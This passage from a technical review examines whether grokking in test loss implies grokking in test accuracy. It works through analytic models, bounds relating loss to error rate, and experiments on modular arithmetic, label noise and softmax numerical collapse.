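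The theorem of Le and colleagues covers every possible classifier, but a training run passes through only a few of them. Loss and accuracy might therefore agree during training even though they can disagree in principle. This can be checked in two models that are simple enough to have formulas for both measures.

### A logistic model in which test loss grows without limit

Beck and colleagues study two clouds of points with opposite labels. The clouds lie on either side of the origin along one axis, so a point's position on that axis determines its label, and there is random noise in d other directions. Reflecting every point in one cloud through the origin gives an equivalent problem with a single label. The informative coordinate is then the same for every point, so its weight acts as a constant, b. The other coordinates of each point are its noise x, a list of d independent normal numbers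 with standard deviation σ.

The model computes f(x) = S·x + b, where S is a list of d weights on the noise. Its answer is right when f is negative, and its cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^f). The best solution makes b very negative and keeps S small, so that the noise can never change the sign of f.

On new data, S·x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖S‖, where ‖S‖ is the length of S. The test accuracy is therefore

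A = Φ(−b/(σ‖S‖))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Accuracy depends only on the ratio of b to σ‖S‖. The test loss depends on both numbers separately, because it is the average of ln(1 + e^f) over this distribution. Multiplying all the weights by 10 leaves accuracy unchanged but alters the loss:

| b | σ‖S‖ | Test accuracy | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
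| −1 | 1 | 84.1% | 0.41 |
| −10 | 10 | 84.1% | 0.87 |
| −100 | 100 | 84.1% | 8.3 |
| −150 | 100 | 93.3% | 2.9 |

The model in the last row is more accurate than the one in the first row, but its loss is about seven times as high because it is far more confident in its mistakes.

The outcome of training depends on λ = d/N, the number of noise directions divided by the number of training examples, and the critical value is 1/2. If the noise in all the training examples lies on one side of some flat boundary through the origin, the model can fit those examples using the noise alone. Wendel's 1962 theorem gives the probability that such a boundary exists. For 100 examples, it is about 2% with 40 noise directions and about 98% with 60. As d and N grow with λ fixed, the probability tends to 0 for λ below 1/2 and to 1 for λ above it.

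When λ is above 1/2, gradient descent uses both routes. It makes b more negative and also lengthens S in a direction that happens to fit the training data. Both grow in proportion to the logarithm of the training time t, so their ratio settles down:

−b/‖S‖ → 1/m

Here m is the margin, the distance from the best such boundary to the nearest training point. Test accuracy levels off at Φ(1/(σm)), which is below 100%. But the weights keep growing, so the mistakes become increasingly confident and the test loss increases without limit. Meanwhile, training accuracy is 100% and the training loss goes to zero.

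The divergence is slow. If σ and m are both 1, accuracy levels off at 84.1%, and late in training both −b and ‖S‖ are close to half of ln t. The test loss then grows as about 0.042 ln t, or roughly 0.1 for every tenfold increase in training time. By test loss, the model gets steadily worse at predicting new data, even though its accuracy hardly changes.

When λ is below 1/2, the noise weights stop growing at some finite length while b keeps falling, so accuracy eventually goes to 100% and test loss to zero. The closer λ is to 1/2, the longer the noise weights become before they stop. If σ is also large, they reach that length quickly, and b takes a very long time to catch up. Until then, the model fits its training data mainly with noise and does badly on new data. Beck and colleagues show runs just below the critical point in which test loss rises and then falls, and test accuracy improves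 late.

The delay is present in the loss itself. A simplified version of the model has just two training points and one noise direction, and it allows a direct calculation of when each loss reaches a given low level. When λ is close to 1/2 and the noise weights settle quickly, the ratio of the two times is

t_test/t_train ≈ 2e^(½ ln²(1 − 2λ))

At λ = 0.495, the test loss takes about 80,000 times as long as the training loss to reach the same level. This ratio does not depend on the level, provided the level is low enough, whereas the ratio in the linear teacher-student model depended heavily on the cut-off.

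Some details of the curves depend on the training setup. With ordinary gradient descent, test accuracy starts rising immediately. With Adam and λ = 0.495, it stays near chance (50%) for a while before it climbs, which looks more like the division run. Beck and colleagues regard this difference as superficial. They also found that the initial length of S can determine whether the test loss rises before it falls.

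The perfect outcome below the critical point depends on having almost no noise along the informative axis. When Beck and colleagues added noise along that axis at λ = 0.4, accuracy leveled off below 100% and the test loss began to diverge late in training. Xu and colleagues describe Beck and colleagues' work as evidence for grokking under asymptotic assumptions rather than a rigorous proof of it. The formulas for accuracy and test loss hold for any values of b and S, so they don't depend on whether grokking has been rigorously proved.

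### A model with one useful feature and many useless ones

Gning and Dohmatob also use two classes, but they train their model on squared error. Each label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One input, the core feature, is cy, where c is a small positive number, so its sign gives the label. The other d inputs, the nuisance features z, are independent of the label and of each other, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

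The prediction is

f = θy + z·w

where w is the list of weights on the nuisance features and θ measures how strongly the model uses the core feature. (It is unrelated to the cut-off θ in threshold accuracy.) The model builds θ from two trained weights, u and v, as θ = cuv. An ideal model would have θ = 1 and w = 0, and its prediction would equal the label.

The answer is right when f has the same sign as y. The nuisance term z·w is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation ‖w‖, the length of w, so test accuracy is

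A = Φ(θ/‖w‖)

The expected squared error on new data is the average of (f − y)². Since f − y = (θ − 1)y + z·w and the two parts are independent,

L = (1 − θ)² + ‖w‖²

As in the logistic model, accuracy depends only on a ratio, so shrinking θ and w by the same factor leaves every answer unchanged but usually changes the loss.

Training can produce two models that the loss and accuracy rank in opposite orders. The outcome depends on weight decay, and Gning and Dohmatob show that what matters is its strength relative to the signal, β = γ/(c(1 − λ)), where γ is the weight decay and λ is again the number of nuisance features per training example. For large data sets with λ below 1 and β below 1, training ends with θ close to 1 − β and ‖w‖ close to β√(λ/(1 − λ)). Compare the end points of two runs:

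| | Run with little data | Run with plenty of data |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance features per example, λ | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Relative weight decay, β | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| θ | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| ‖w‖ | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| Squared error | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Test accuracy | 90.9% | 99.95% |

The run with little data has the lower loss, but it misclassifies about 9% of examples, compared with about 0.05% for the run with plenty of data and strong weight decay. In the latter run, the model's outputs cluster tightly around 0.25 and −0.25. Almost all of them have the right sign, but their squared error is high because they are far from the targets of 1 and −1. With little data, the outputs are centered closer to the targets but vary so much that some have the wrong sign.

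In this model, a low loss still guarantees high accuracy. For any L below 1, the formulas imply that accuracy is at least Φ(√((1 − L)/L)), so a squared error of 0.2 guarantees an accuracy of at least 97.7%. Without the assumption that errors are normally distributed, it would guarantee only 80%, because each mistake has a squared error of at least 1 when the targets are 1 and −1.

Within a single run, the two measures agree much better. When the core signal is very weak, training has a fast phase and a slow phase. In the fast phase, θ hardly moves while the nuisance weights adjust to fit the training data. In the slow phase, θ gradually rises and the nuisance weights shrink along with it, staying close to

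‖w‖ = (1 − θ)√(λ/(1 − λ))

The table below follows a run with λ = 0.9 and no weight decay, starting from θ = 0.1 and ‖w‖ = 1, in the limit of a very weak signal and a large data set:

| Point in training | θ | ‖w‖ | Squared error on test data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1 | 1 | 1.81 | 54.0% |
| End of the fast phase | 0.1 | 2.7 | 8.1 | 51.5% |
| Slow phase | 0.3 | 2.1 | 4.9 | 55.7% |
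| | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 63.1% |
| | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 90.9% |
| | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 99.9% |

By the end of the fast phase, training accuracy is 99.96% and the squared error on the training data is 0.081. The squared error on the test data is 100 times as large, and more than four times its starting value. Test accuracy has fallen by less than three percentage points because it was already close to chance. In the slow phase that follows, test loss and test accuracy depend only on θ, so each rise in θ lowers the loss and raises the accuracy.

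Even in this run, the moment with the higher test accuracy can have either a higher or a lower test loss. Test accuracy passes its starting value of 54% when θ reaches 0.23, but the test loss doesn't return to its starting value until θ reaches 0.57. Between those points, both accuracy and loss are higher than they were before training.

The length of the slow phase depends on c and λ through its natural unit of time, 1/(2c(1 − λ)), which is 500 for c = 0.01 and λ = 0.9. Starting from θ = 0.1, the model needs about 3.8 of these units, or 1,900, to reach a test accuracy of 95%. With a step size of 0.5, that is about 3,800 steps of gradient descent. Halving the signal doubles the delay. In simulations with 400 examples and 360 nuisance features, Gning and Dohmatob found that the time needed to reach 95% agreed with their formula.

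Weight decay can stop a run partway through the table. With β = 0.2, the model stops at θ = 0.8 and never reaches 95% accuracy, although judging by its training data, it would seem to have learned the task. For λ = 0.9, the relative weight decay has to be below about 0.17 for the model to reach 95%.

When there are almost as many nuisance features as examples, even learning the core feature completely may not give high accuracy. With suitably small weight decay, θ then approaches 1 while ‖w‖ approaches a fixed value r, because even a tiny shortfall in θ allows large nuisance weights. The squared error levels off at r² and accuracy at Φ(1/r). If r is 0.8, the model ends with a squared error of 0.64 and an accuracy of 89.4%. The run with plenty of data in the earlier comparison ended with only a slightly lower loss, 0.57, but made about 200 times fewer mistakes.

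## When a late fall in loss brings a late rise in accuracy

The main evidence that grokking in loss implies grokking in accuracy is one training run by Kumar and colleagues, in which test loss fell late and test accuracy rose at the same time. The bounds on the error rate help explain why loss and accuracy changed together in that run. They also show what else must be true of a run, besides grokking in loss, to guarantee grokking in accuracy.

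### The modular addition run

The network learned addition modulo 23. Its input was a list of 46 zeros and ones that marked the two numbers. It had one hidden layer of 100 units and an output for each of the 23 possible answers. Kumar and colleagues trained it on 90% of the 529 pairs, leaving about 53 for testing. They used squared error and plain gradient descent, without weight decay. The weights grew during training, so the delay can't have come from large weights slowly shrinking to the size of a general solution. The researchers saw the same curves for most other moduli, such as 13 and 31.

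Training accuracy reached 100% at about epoch 2,000, when the training loss was about 0.06. The training loss then kept falling towards zero. The test loss rose at first and dropped below 0.06 only around epochs 3,000 to 4,000, which is when test accuracy rose.

Until then, test accuracy was zero. According to Kumar and colleagues, the network first fits its training pairs almost as a linear model would, by adjusting how it combines the features it started with. This classifies the training pairs correctly but makes the predictions for the test pairs worse. Test loss rises because the errors get larger, while test accuracy stays at zero because the answers were already wrong.

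An accuracy of zero is worse than guessing, which would get two or three of the 53 pairs right. This may be because each answer appears exactly once in every row and column of the complete table. If the pair (a, b) is in the test data, its answer is missing from the training entries in row a and column b. A network that scored each answer by adding what it had learned about a and b separately would then rank the right answer near the bottom.

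Kumar and colleagues treat 0.06 as the loss that corresponds to perfect classification and note that test accuracy rises when the test loss reaches it. This is only a rule of thumb, but the bound for squared error gives a firmer argument if the loss sums the errors over all 23 outputs. It probably does, because if it averaged them, a network that always output zeros would have a loss of 1/23, or about 0.043, which is already below 0.06. With a summed loss, each mistake contributes at least 0.5, so the test loss is at least 0.5 while every test answer is wrong. Once the loss is below 0.06, at most 12% of the answers can be wrong, so accuracy must have risen from zero to at least 88%.

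On that reading, the fall in test loss forced accuracy up in this run. But the argument relies on two facts that the definition of grokking in loss doesn't guarantee: test accuracy was zero on the plateau, and test loss ended up low. Kumar and colleagues also cite the loss curves from Power and colleagues' division run, but a second run that shows both patterns can't establish the claim either.

### Conditions that force accuracy to rise

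For a classifier scored by cross-entropy, with K classes, test accuracy must rise late if all of these conditions hold:

- The training loss falls early to well below ln 2, or 0.69.
- During the plateau, the test loss is above ln K, and a few examples with very high losses don't account for most of it.
- The test loss later falls to well below ln 2.

The first condition guarantees high training accuracy early on. The other two guarantee that test accuracy is low during the plateau and high at the end. Here is a run with ten classes, where ln K is 2.30:

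| Point in the run | Average loss | Largest loss on any example | What this guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, early | 0.02 | any | accuracy of at least 97% |
| Test data, plateau | 6 | 8 | accuracy of at most 35% |
| Test data, end | 0.05 | any | accuracy of at least 93% |

Test accuracy has to rise by at least 57 percentage points between the plateau and the end, whatever the network has learned.

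If the largest loss on the plateau were 80 instead of 8, test accuracy could already be 95% there and wouldn't have to rise. Using the median test loss avoids this problem. The model misclassifies every example with a loss above ln K and correctly classifies every example with a loss below ln 2. So if the median test loss is above 2.30 on the plateau and below 0.69 at the end, accuracy must go from at most 50% to at least 50%. Other percentiles give stronger guarantees. If nine tenths of the test examples have a loss above 2.30 on the plateau and nine tenths have a loss below 0.69 at the end, accuracy must rise from at most 10% to at least 90%.

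We can tell from these conditions when accuracy rises and the minimum amount it rises by, but not how sharply it rises. If the test loss takes 50,000 steps to fall from its plateau to its final level, accuracy could climb gradually throughout. Kumar and colleagues include a sharp rise in their definition of grokking in accuracy, so even a run that meets all three conditions might not satisfy it.

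A high squared-error loss doesn't guarantee low accuracy, so only the accuracy curve can show that the network in the modular addition run was doing badly on the plateau.

The definition of grokking in loss sets no levels for either loss, so a run can meet it without meeting these conditions.

### A late fall in loss with accuracy at chance

Gning and Dohmatob's two-class model is an exact example of a test loss that falls late but never gets low. Its test loss and test accuracy depend only on θ, its reliance on the informative core feature, and on the length of w, the vector of its weights on the nuisance features.

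Gning and Dohmatob mostly study training sets with more examples than nuisance features. When there are fewer examples than nuisance features, the model can fit every training label with the nuisance features alone, so using the core feature barely lowers the training loss. They show that, with weight decay, θ then shrinks to zero and test accuracy ends at 50%, the level of guessing.

Their equations also give the test loss in this case. The training data constrain w only in as many directions as there are examples. In all the other directions nothing acts on w except weight decay, which shrinks it very slowly. Suppose there are 100 nuisance features per example, and training starts with θ = 0.1 and a random w of length 10. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.001, the run goes as follows:

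| Steps | Training loss | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 101 | 101 | 50.4% |
| 10 | almost 0 | 100 | 50.4% |
| 35,000 | almost 0 | 50 | 50.3% |
| 230,000 | almost 0 | 2 | 50.0% |
| End | almost 0 | 1.01 | 50.0% |

The training loss collapses within ten steps, while the test loss barely changes. Tens of thousands of steps later, the test loss falls by 99%. This is a clear case of grokking in loss, but test accuracy never rises.

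The reason is that the final test loss is still too high to guarantee anything about accuracy. The targets are 1 and −1, so a model that always outputs zero has a squared error of 1 without learning anything about the label. In this run, the model sheds large random errors and ends with a loss slightly above 1. The same slow decay drives the late fall in test loss in Xu and colleagues' simplest case, but there the model has nothing to learn beyond removing the random errors.

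A defender of the claim could argue that this example doesn't fit the definition. Kumar and colleagues write that the test loss eventually falls "as the network generalizes", and this model never learns to classify new examples. But that reading would make the claim close to circular, because a run would count as grokking in loss only if the network also started giving right answers on new examples, which is most of what the claim is supposed to establish.

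### Confident mistakes on the plateau

In other cases, the test loss does end up low, but accuracy was already high while the test loss was on its plateau. Suppose a two-class network gets all its training examples and 95% of its test examples right, and on every example the logit of the class it chooses is higher than the other by g. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−g)) on a right answer and ln(1 + e^g) on a wrong one. As training increases g from 3 to 40, the training loss falls from 0.05 to almost zero, but the test loss rises from 0.20 to 2.0. If adding weight decay then shrinks the logits until g is 3 again, the test loss falls back to 0.20.

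The network gives the same answers throughout, so accuracy stays at 95%. At its peak, the test loss is well above ln 2, but nearly all of it comes from the 5% of examples that the network gets wrong, each with a loss of 40. The bound therefore guarantees only that the error rate is at least 3.3%.

Researchers can also rescale the logits after training, without changing the weights. This method, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number, the temperature, chosen to minimize the loss on a separate validation set. In the example above, a temperature of about 13.6 would reduce the loss at the peak from 2.0 to 0.20 without changing any of the model's answers.

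Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Hoc Reversal*, applied temperature scaling at every epoch of training. They trained a ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 photographs with labels from human annotators. Almost none of the labels were wrong in one set, about 17% in another, and about 40% in the worst. With noisier labels, test loss worsened much more during training than test error did, and the best epoch by loss could differ from the best epoch by error.

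On the worst set of labels, the test loss fell, rose and fell again. Temperature scaling removed this shape from the loss curve. The best temperature also grew during training, which indicates that the network was becoming more overconfident. In some other runs, temperature scaling instead produced a rise and second fall that the original loss curve didn't have.

A run's loss curves before and after temperature scaling share the same accuracy curve. One test loss can rise and fall while the other doesn't, so the shape of a loss curve alone can't determine what accuracy does. Scaling can also change which of two runs has the lower loss, as it did when Ranjan and colleagues compared two ways of setting the learning rate at epoch 50 for a network that sorted satellite photographs into 62 types of land use.

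This is strong evidence that overconfidence can create a hump in the test loss, but it isn't an example of flat accuracy, because on the worst set of labels the test error also fell, rose and fell again. Temperature scaling removed the hump from the loss but not from the error, so in that run the rescaled loss didn't show a change in the model's answers.

In *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020) instead reduced overconfidence during training. They set a small positive "flood level" for the training loss and reversed gradient descent whenever the loss was below it. The training loss therefore falls early and then hovers around the flood level. In most of their settings, the test loss fell, rose and then fell again, ending lower than under ordinary training. These runs fit the definition of grokking in loss.

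Flooding, a method aimed at overconfidence, left accuracy almost unchanged in some settings and improved it in others. For a ResNet44 on CIFAR-10, final test accuracy was 75.38% without flooding and 75.31% with it. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, it was 46.00% without flooding and 45.83% with it. But when the researchers also varied the training images and lowered the learning rate in stages, flooding raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.05% to 89.61%. On artificial data with 10% of the labels flipped, it raised accuracy from 78.4% to 83.6% in one task. These figures compare the ends of separate runs, so they can't show that accuracy stayed level while the test loss fell within one run.

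Test loss and test accuracy disagree more mildly in the logistic model of Beck and colleagues. Near the model's critical point, under plain gradient descent, test loss rises and then falls, while test accuracy improves from the start. Beck and colleagues still call this grokking because test accuracy reaches 90% long after training accuracy does. The same run would count as grokking only in loss under a definition that requires accuracy to stay flat before it jumps.

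### An experiment with ten blobs

The most direct attempt at a counterexample is *Grokking in loss doesn't necessarily imply grokking in accuracy* (2026), a blog post by Ziming Liu, the first author of *Omnigrok*. Liu trained a small ResNet to classify artificial images of 28 by 28 pixels into ten classes, each with a smooth bright spot, or blob, in a different part of the image. Liu trained the network on 512 images for 100 steps, using Adam, cross-entropy and no weight decay, and tested it on another 512. The experiment was run at noise levels of 0, 0.15 and 0.3.

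At noise levels of 0 and 0.15, the test loss fell clearly later than the training loss. Accuracy showed no significant delay at any noise level, though there was a small one at 0.15. At 0.3, the network never generalized perfectly.

If test accuracy was already high while test loss was still high, the plateau condition must have failed. Either the average loss was below ln 10, where the bound does not guarantee any mistakes, or a few confident mistakes kept the average high. This is the same pattern as in the constructed two-class example, and it would refute the claim that grokking in loss always implies grokking in accuracy.

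However, the experiment is weak evidence. An AI agent wrote much of the post, and Liu notes that the code still has a bug. The run is also very short, and the post gives results for only one set of random seeds.

In the run without noise, the test set should contain the same ten images as the training set. The noise setting controls both the random noise on each pixel and the variation in the blobs, so at zero all images of a class should be identical. A delay in the test loss then can't be explained by slow generalization to new images, since there weren't any. The cause might be the bug or batch normalization, a common component of ResNets that rescales a layer's values. Batch normalization uses averages over the current batch during training, but during testing it uses running averages from earlier steps, which can be out of date only a few dozen steps into training.

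The images do differ at a noise level of 0.15, so that run is the better example. But it is also the only run in which accuracy lagged slightly, and its test loss was lower than its training loss at some steps, which Liu did not expect. A convincing version would need working code, several random seeds and the loss on each test example, to check whether a few confident mistakes explain the delay.

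### Double descent with wrong labels

In epoch-wise double descent, the test loss or test error falls, rises and falls again during training. This resembles grokking in loss, and much of the research on it uses training data with deliberately wrong labels. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained three simple networks of different sizes on CIFAR-10 after changing 30% of the training labels. The largest network learned the correctly labeled images in the first 100 epochs. It then learned the wrong labels too, and its test loss rose until about epoch 7,000. The test loss then fell again, and training continued to epoch 100,000.

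The two smaller networks behaved differently, although they eventually fitted both the right and the wrong labels about equally well. The medium-sized network's test loss never rose, and the smallest network's rose and never fell again, even though both trained for a million epochs. So fitting the training data closely and then training for much longer doesn't guarantee a late fall in test loss.

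Kubo and colleagues identified these phases from the loss curves. The condition that the training loss falls early to well below ln 2 needs care here, because the network learns the correctly labeled and wrongly labeled examples at different times. As long as its predictions disagree with the given labels on the wrongly labeled 30%, its average training loss must be at least 0.3 × ln 2, or 0.21. In the largest network, the loss on those examples began to fall steeply only at around epoch 1,000. The network therefore fits the correctly labeled images well before it fits the training data as a whole, and the length of the delay differs greatly depending on which fit it is measured from.

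Wrong labels can change the network's answers on new images as well as its confidence in them. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) examined a double descent run in which test accuracy fell and later recovered. When they removed the label noise, the double descent disappeared. Late falls in test loss under label noise may therefore come with improvements in accuracy, and they are counterexamples only if the accuracy curve stays flat.

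Even then, recovering from a dip differs from the pattern in modular arithmetic, where test accuracy starts near or below chance and first becomes high long after training accuracy does. A network that reaches 60% test accuracy early, drops to 50% while it learns wrong labels and then returns to 60% has a late rise in accuracy, but it only regains the accuracy it lost.

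## The case for studying loss, and the replies to it

A run can grok in loss without grokking in accuracy, so Kumar and colleagues can't justify studying loss by calling it the stronger condition. Their other reasons don't depend on that claim. Training minimizes the loss, the loss keeps changing when accuracy is stuck at 0% or 100%, and it has no cut-off for a researcher to adjust.

### What gradient descent follows

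Kumar and colleagues write that "loss, not accuracy, guides training dynamics". This is true of the training loss, but grokking in loss means a late fall in the test loss, which the weight updates don't use.

Let ∇L_train be the gradient of the training loss, the direction in the space of weights in which it rises fastest, and let ∇L_test be the same for the test loss. Gradient descent without weight decay moves the weights along −∇L_train. If the steps are small, and one unit of time stands for one unit of learning rate, the two losses change at the rates

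dL_train/dt = −‖∇L_train‖²

dL_test/dt = −∇L_test · ∇L_train

The training loss cannot rise, because the squared length of its gradient is never negative. The test loss falls if the training and test gradients point in broadly the same direction and rises if they point in broadly opposite directions, as they do early in many runs that grok in loss.

Weight decay of strength γ adds −γ w · ∇L_test to the rate of change of the test loss, where w is the vector of weights. Once the network fits its training data, this term can dominate, so a late fall in test loss may be due mostly to weight decay rather than the training loss. Under plain gradient descent, training with weight decay minimizes L_train + (γ/2)‖w‖². *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) plots both parts of this sum. At first the training cross-entropy fell while the weights grew, and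 later both parts fell.

A network can also fit its training data without the test loss falling. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* reports an experiment on addition modulo 97 that varied how the table was split into training and test sets, while keeping the network, the optimizer and the share of the table used for training the same. The network grokked with a random split, but when the split always put (a, b) and (b, a) in the same set, test loss didn't fall and test accuracy stayed low in all ten repetitions. Training loss had similar recurring spikes with both kinds of split. When the researchers reduced the share of mirrored pairs kept together from 100% towards 70%, grokking gradually returned.

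The remaining argument for studying loss is theoretical. Test loss has an equation like the one above because it changes smoothly with the weights, while test accuracy moves in steps and has no useful gradient. A theory of how the weights move is therefore enough to predict test loss, but predicting accuracy also requires assumptions about the errors.

### Training after perfect accuracy

Accuracy can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so the loss can keep changing while accuracy stays at either limit. This happened at both limits in Kumar and colleagues' modular addition run.

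Training continues after perfect accuracy because a right answer still has some cross-entropy. Define the margin m of an example as the logit of the right class minus the logarithm of the sum of e^z over all the other classes, where z is a class's logit. The loss on the example is then ln(1 + e^(−m)), and gradient descent pushes the right logit upwards with strength e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m)), which is the probability that the network still gives to wrong answers:

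| Margin m | Probability of the right class | Loss | Push on the right logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

The network is right in every row, but the gradient never quite reaches zero. With plain gradient descent, the weights move more and more slowly as the gradient shrinks. Adam divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so its steps can stay almost as large as before even when the gradients are tiny. With squared error, the gradient with respect to each output is proportional to that output's distance from its target.

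The loss shows that a network with perfect training accuracy is still changing, but not what kind of change is taking place. The weights could be moving towards a general solution, or the network could just be getting more confident in the answers it already gives.

### Lower loss with the same answers

Prieto and colleagues found that the second kind of change dominates many runs after the network fits its training data. They trained two small networks without weight decay, an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 200 units and a one-layer transformer. The task was mostly addition modulo 113, with 40% of the pairs used for training.

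In many networks, scaling up the weights scales up the logits. Suppose a network has L layers, uses ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) and has no bias terms (constants added at each layer). Multiplying all its weights by c then multiplies every logit by c^L. With three layers, a 1% increase in the weights increases the logits by about 3%. The network's answers stay the same, but its training loss falls if all its training answers are right.

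Prieto and colleagues call this naïve loss minimization. To see how much of the training it accounts for, they measured the cosine of the angle between the weight updates and the direction that only scales the logits. A cosine of 1 would mean that the two directions were identical. After the networks had fitted their training data, the cosine rose to as much as 0.9 in the output layers. The networks with bias terms behaved similarly, although scaling all their weights doesn't scale the logits exactly.

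They then removed this part of the training. Their method, ⊥Grad, subtracts from each gradient its component along the current weights:

∇⊥L = ∇L − (w · ∇L / w · w) w

With this change, the networks generalized without a long period of overfitting first. In one comparison, a network trained this way reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, in a setting where networks usually make no progress on test data without weight decay. This is strong evidence that scaling the logits causes much of the delay in these tasks. It would also explain why weight decay helps, since decay pulls the weights back along the direction that scales the logits.

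Loss has no cut-off like the one in threshold accuracy, but its value depends on the scale of the logits, and details of the training setup can determine that scale. A clear example comes from Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*. They trained a transformer on addition modulo 31 with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Adam adds a small constant to the number it divides by, partly to avoid dividing by zero. Barron and colleagues show that the margin should stop growing at about the logarithm of 1 over this constant, and their experiments agreed:

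| Adam's constant | Final margin | Training loss at that margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 17.9 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 100.0% |
| 10⁻¹² | 27.4 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 99.6% |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 36.8 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 99.0% |

The loss at the final margin differs by a factor of more than 100 million between the first row and the last, but test accuracy is almost the same. On a logarithmic plot, the last run would seem to have learned far more than the first.

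### When rounding stops learning

Very large margins also cause a numerical problem, because computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, float32, adding a number smaller than about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 gives exactly 1. Standard software for cross-entropy computes 1 + e^(−m), so once the margin m exceeds about 16.6, the computed loss is ln 1, or zero, and the computed gradient on the correct logit is also zero. For example, logits of 9, −9 and −9 give a margin of 17.3 and a true loss of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, but the standard functions return zero. The limit on the margin is about 36.7 in the 64-bit format and only about 5.5 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format.

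Prieto and colleagues call this Softmax Collapse. At every epoch, they counted the training examples it affected. Generalization stopped when the collapse began, which happened earlier in float32 than in float64. It began earlier still with smaller training sets, sometimes before test accuracy had improved at all. To test the cause directly, they set the gradient on the correct logit to zero, which stopped generalization in much the same way.

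They also replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows more slowly, x + 1 for positive logits and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. Networks that had stayed at chance on the test data then grokked without weight decay, even though their weights grew considerably. So when a network appears never to generalize, numerical error may have stopped it from learning further. A training loss of exactly zero is a warning sign of this, because the true cross-entropy is always positive.

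Long runs without weight decay also often show "slingshots", in which the training loss stays near zero for a while and then spikes. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traces these spikes to the same rounding error. Normally, the upward push on the right logit exactly balances the downward pushes on the wrong ones. After the collapse, only the downward pushes remain. They make the average output weights and the average internal features grow together exponentially, until the margins of some examples drop below the limit and the gradients of those examples suddenly reappear. Adam has by then adjusted to tiny gradients, so it takes a step typically about 50 times as large as the one before, and the loss jumps to the level of random guessing. Computing only the loss in float64, with everything else left in float32, removed the spikes.

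In modular division, Liu, Cao and colleagues saw test accuracy go up a step at each spike, but Barron and colleagues found that the spikes can also do harm. They rewrote the cross-entropy so that the software never adds the tiny number to 1 directly. In a task that adds squares modulo 97, without weight decay, the standard version reached 61% test accuracy and then fell to 23% after a spike at around step 1,250. The corrected version continued smoothly to 85%. In the modulo 31 task, with weight decay, the correction raised final test accuracy in float32 from 94% to 100%.

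Barron and colleagues note that margins this large are uncommon in standard large-scale training. They matter for grokking because researchers studying it train small networks for a very long time on data that is easy to memorize.

Squared error largely avoids the problem, because scaling up the outputs makes them overshoot their targets, which eventually raises the loss. Prieto and colleagues use this to explain why Kumar and colleagues, among others, saw grokking without weight decay in small networks trained on squared error. They also found that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalize in the same settings, so switching to squared error doesn't fully solve the problem.

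### A regression task with no natural accuracy

The main task in Kumar and colleagues' paper is the best example of what we can learn from loss. The network has to predict a number, so any accuracy curve would depend on a cut-off for what counts as correct, while the squared error does not. In this model, the squared error also splits into parts with clear meanings.

Each input x is a list of D random numbers, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/D. The target depends on a single hidden direction β:

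y(x) = ½(β · x)²

The network has one hidden layer of N units:

f(x) = (α/N) Σ φ(wᵢ · x), with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h²

Here wᵢ is the list of weights into unit i, α sets the scale of the output, and ε sets how much each unit responds to the square of its input. Training adjusts only the wᵢ, by plain gradient descent without weight decay.

Let w̄ be the average of the wᵢ, and let M be the average of the matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ, which records the directions in which the weights point. The network's output is then

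f(x) = α w̄ · x + (αε/2) xᵀMx

The first term is linear in the input and the second is quadratic. The target has no linear part, so a perfect network would have w̄ = 0 and M = ββᵀ/(αε), with all its weights along the hidden direction.

Kumar and colleagues argue that the network starts out in what researchers call the lazy regime. While the weights stay close to their starting values w₀, a network behaves approximately as

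f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

This is a linear model whose features are the fixed gradients ∇f(w₀, x). In the rich regime, the weights move far enough to change the features, which is called feature learning.

In this task, the initial features suit linear functions, which are useless for predicting the target over all possible inputs. The lazy network learns a pattern at a rate proportional to the pattern's eigenvalue, which is 1/D for linear functions and 2ε²/D² for most quadratic ones. (The paper's main text leaves out the square on ε, but the derivation in its appendix has it.) With D = 100 and ε = 0.5, the network learns linear functions 200 times as fast as most quadratic ones. In a small training set, some linear functions match the targets by chance, and the network uses them to fit the data.

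The test loss shows this happening:

L_test = ¼(‖β‖²/D − αε Tr M/D)² + ‖αεM − ββᵀ‖²/(2D²) + α²‖w̄‖²/D

where Tr M is the sum of the diagonal entries of M. The first term measures whether the weights have the right overall size, the second whether they point in the right direction, and the third how much the network relies on linear functions. In the run that Kumar and colleagues plotted, the third term rose at the start and caused the peak in the test loss. From around epoch 1,000 to 2,000, the weights began to line up with β and the linear part shrank, so the test loss finally fell. As in the modular addition run, the weights grew during training, so shrinking weights can't explain the delay.

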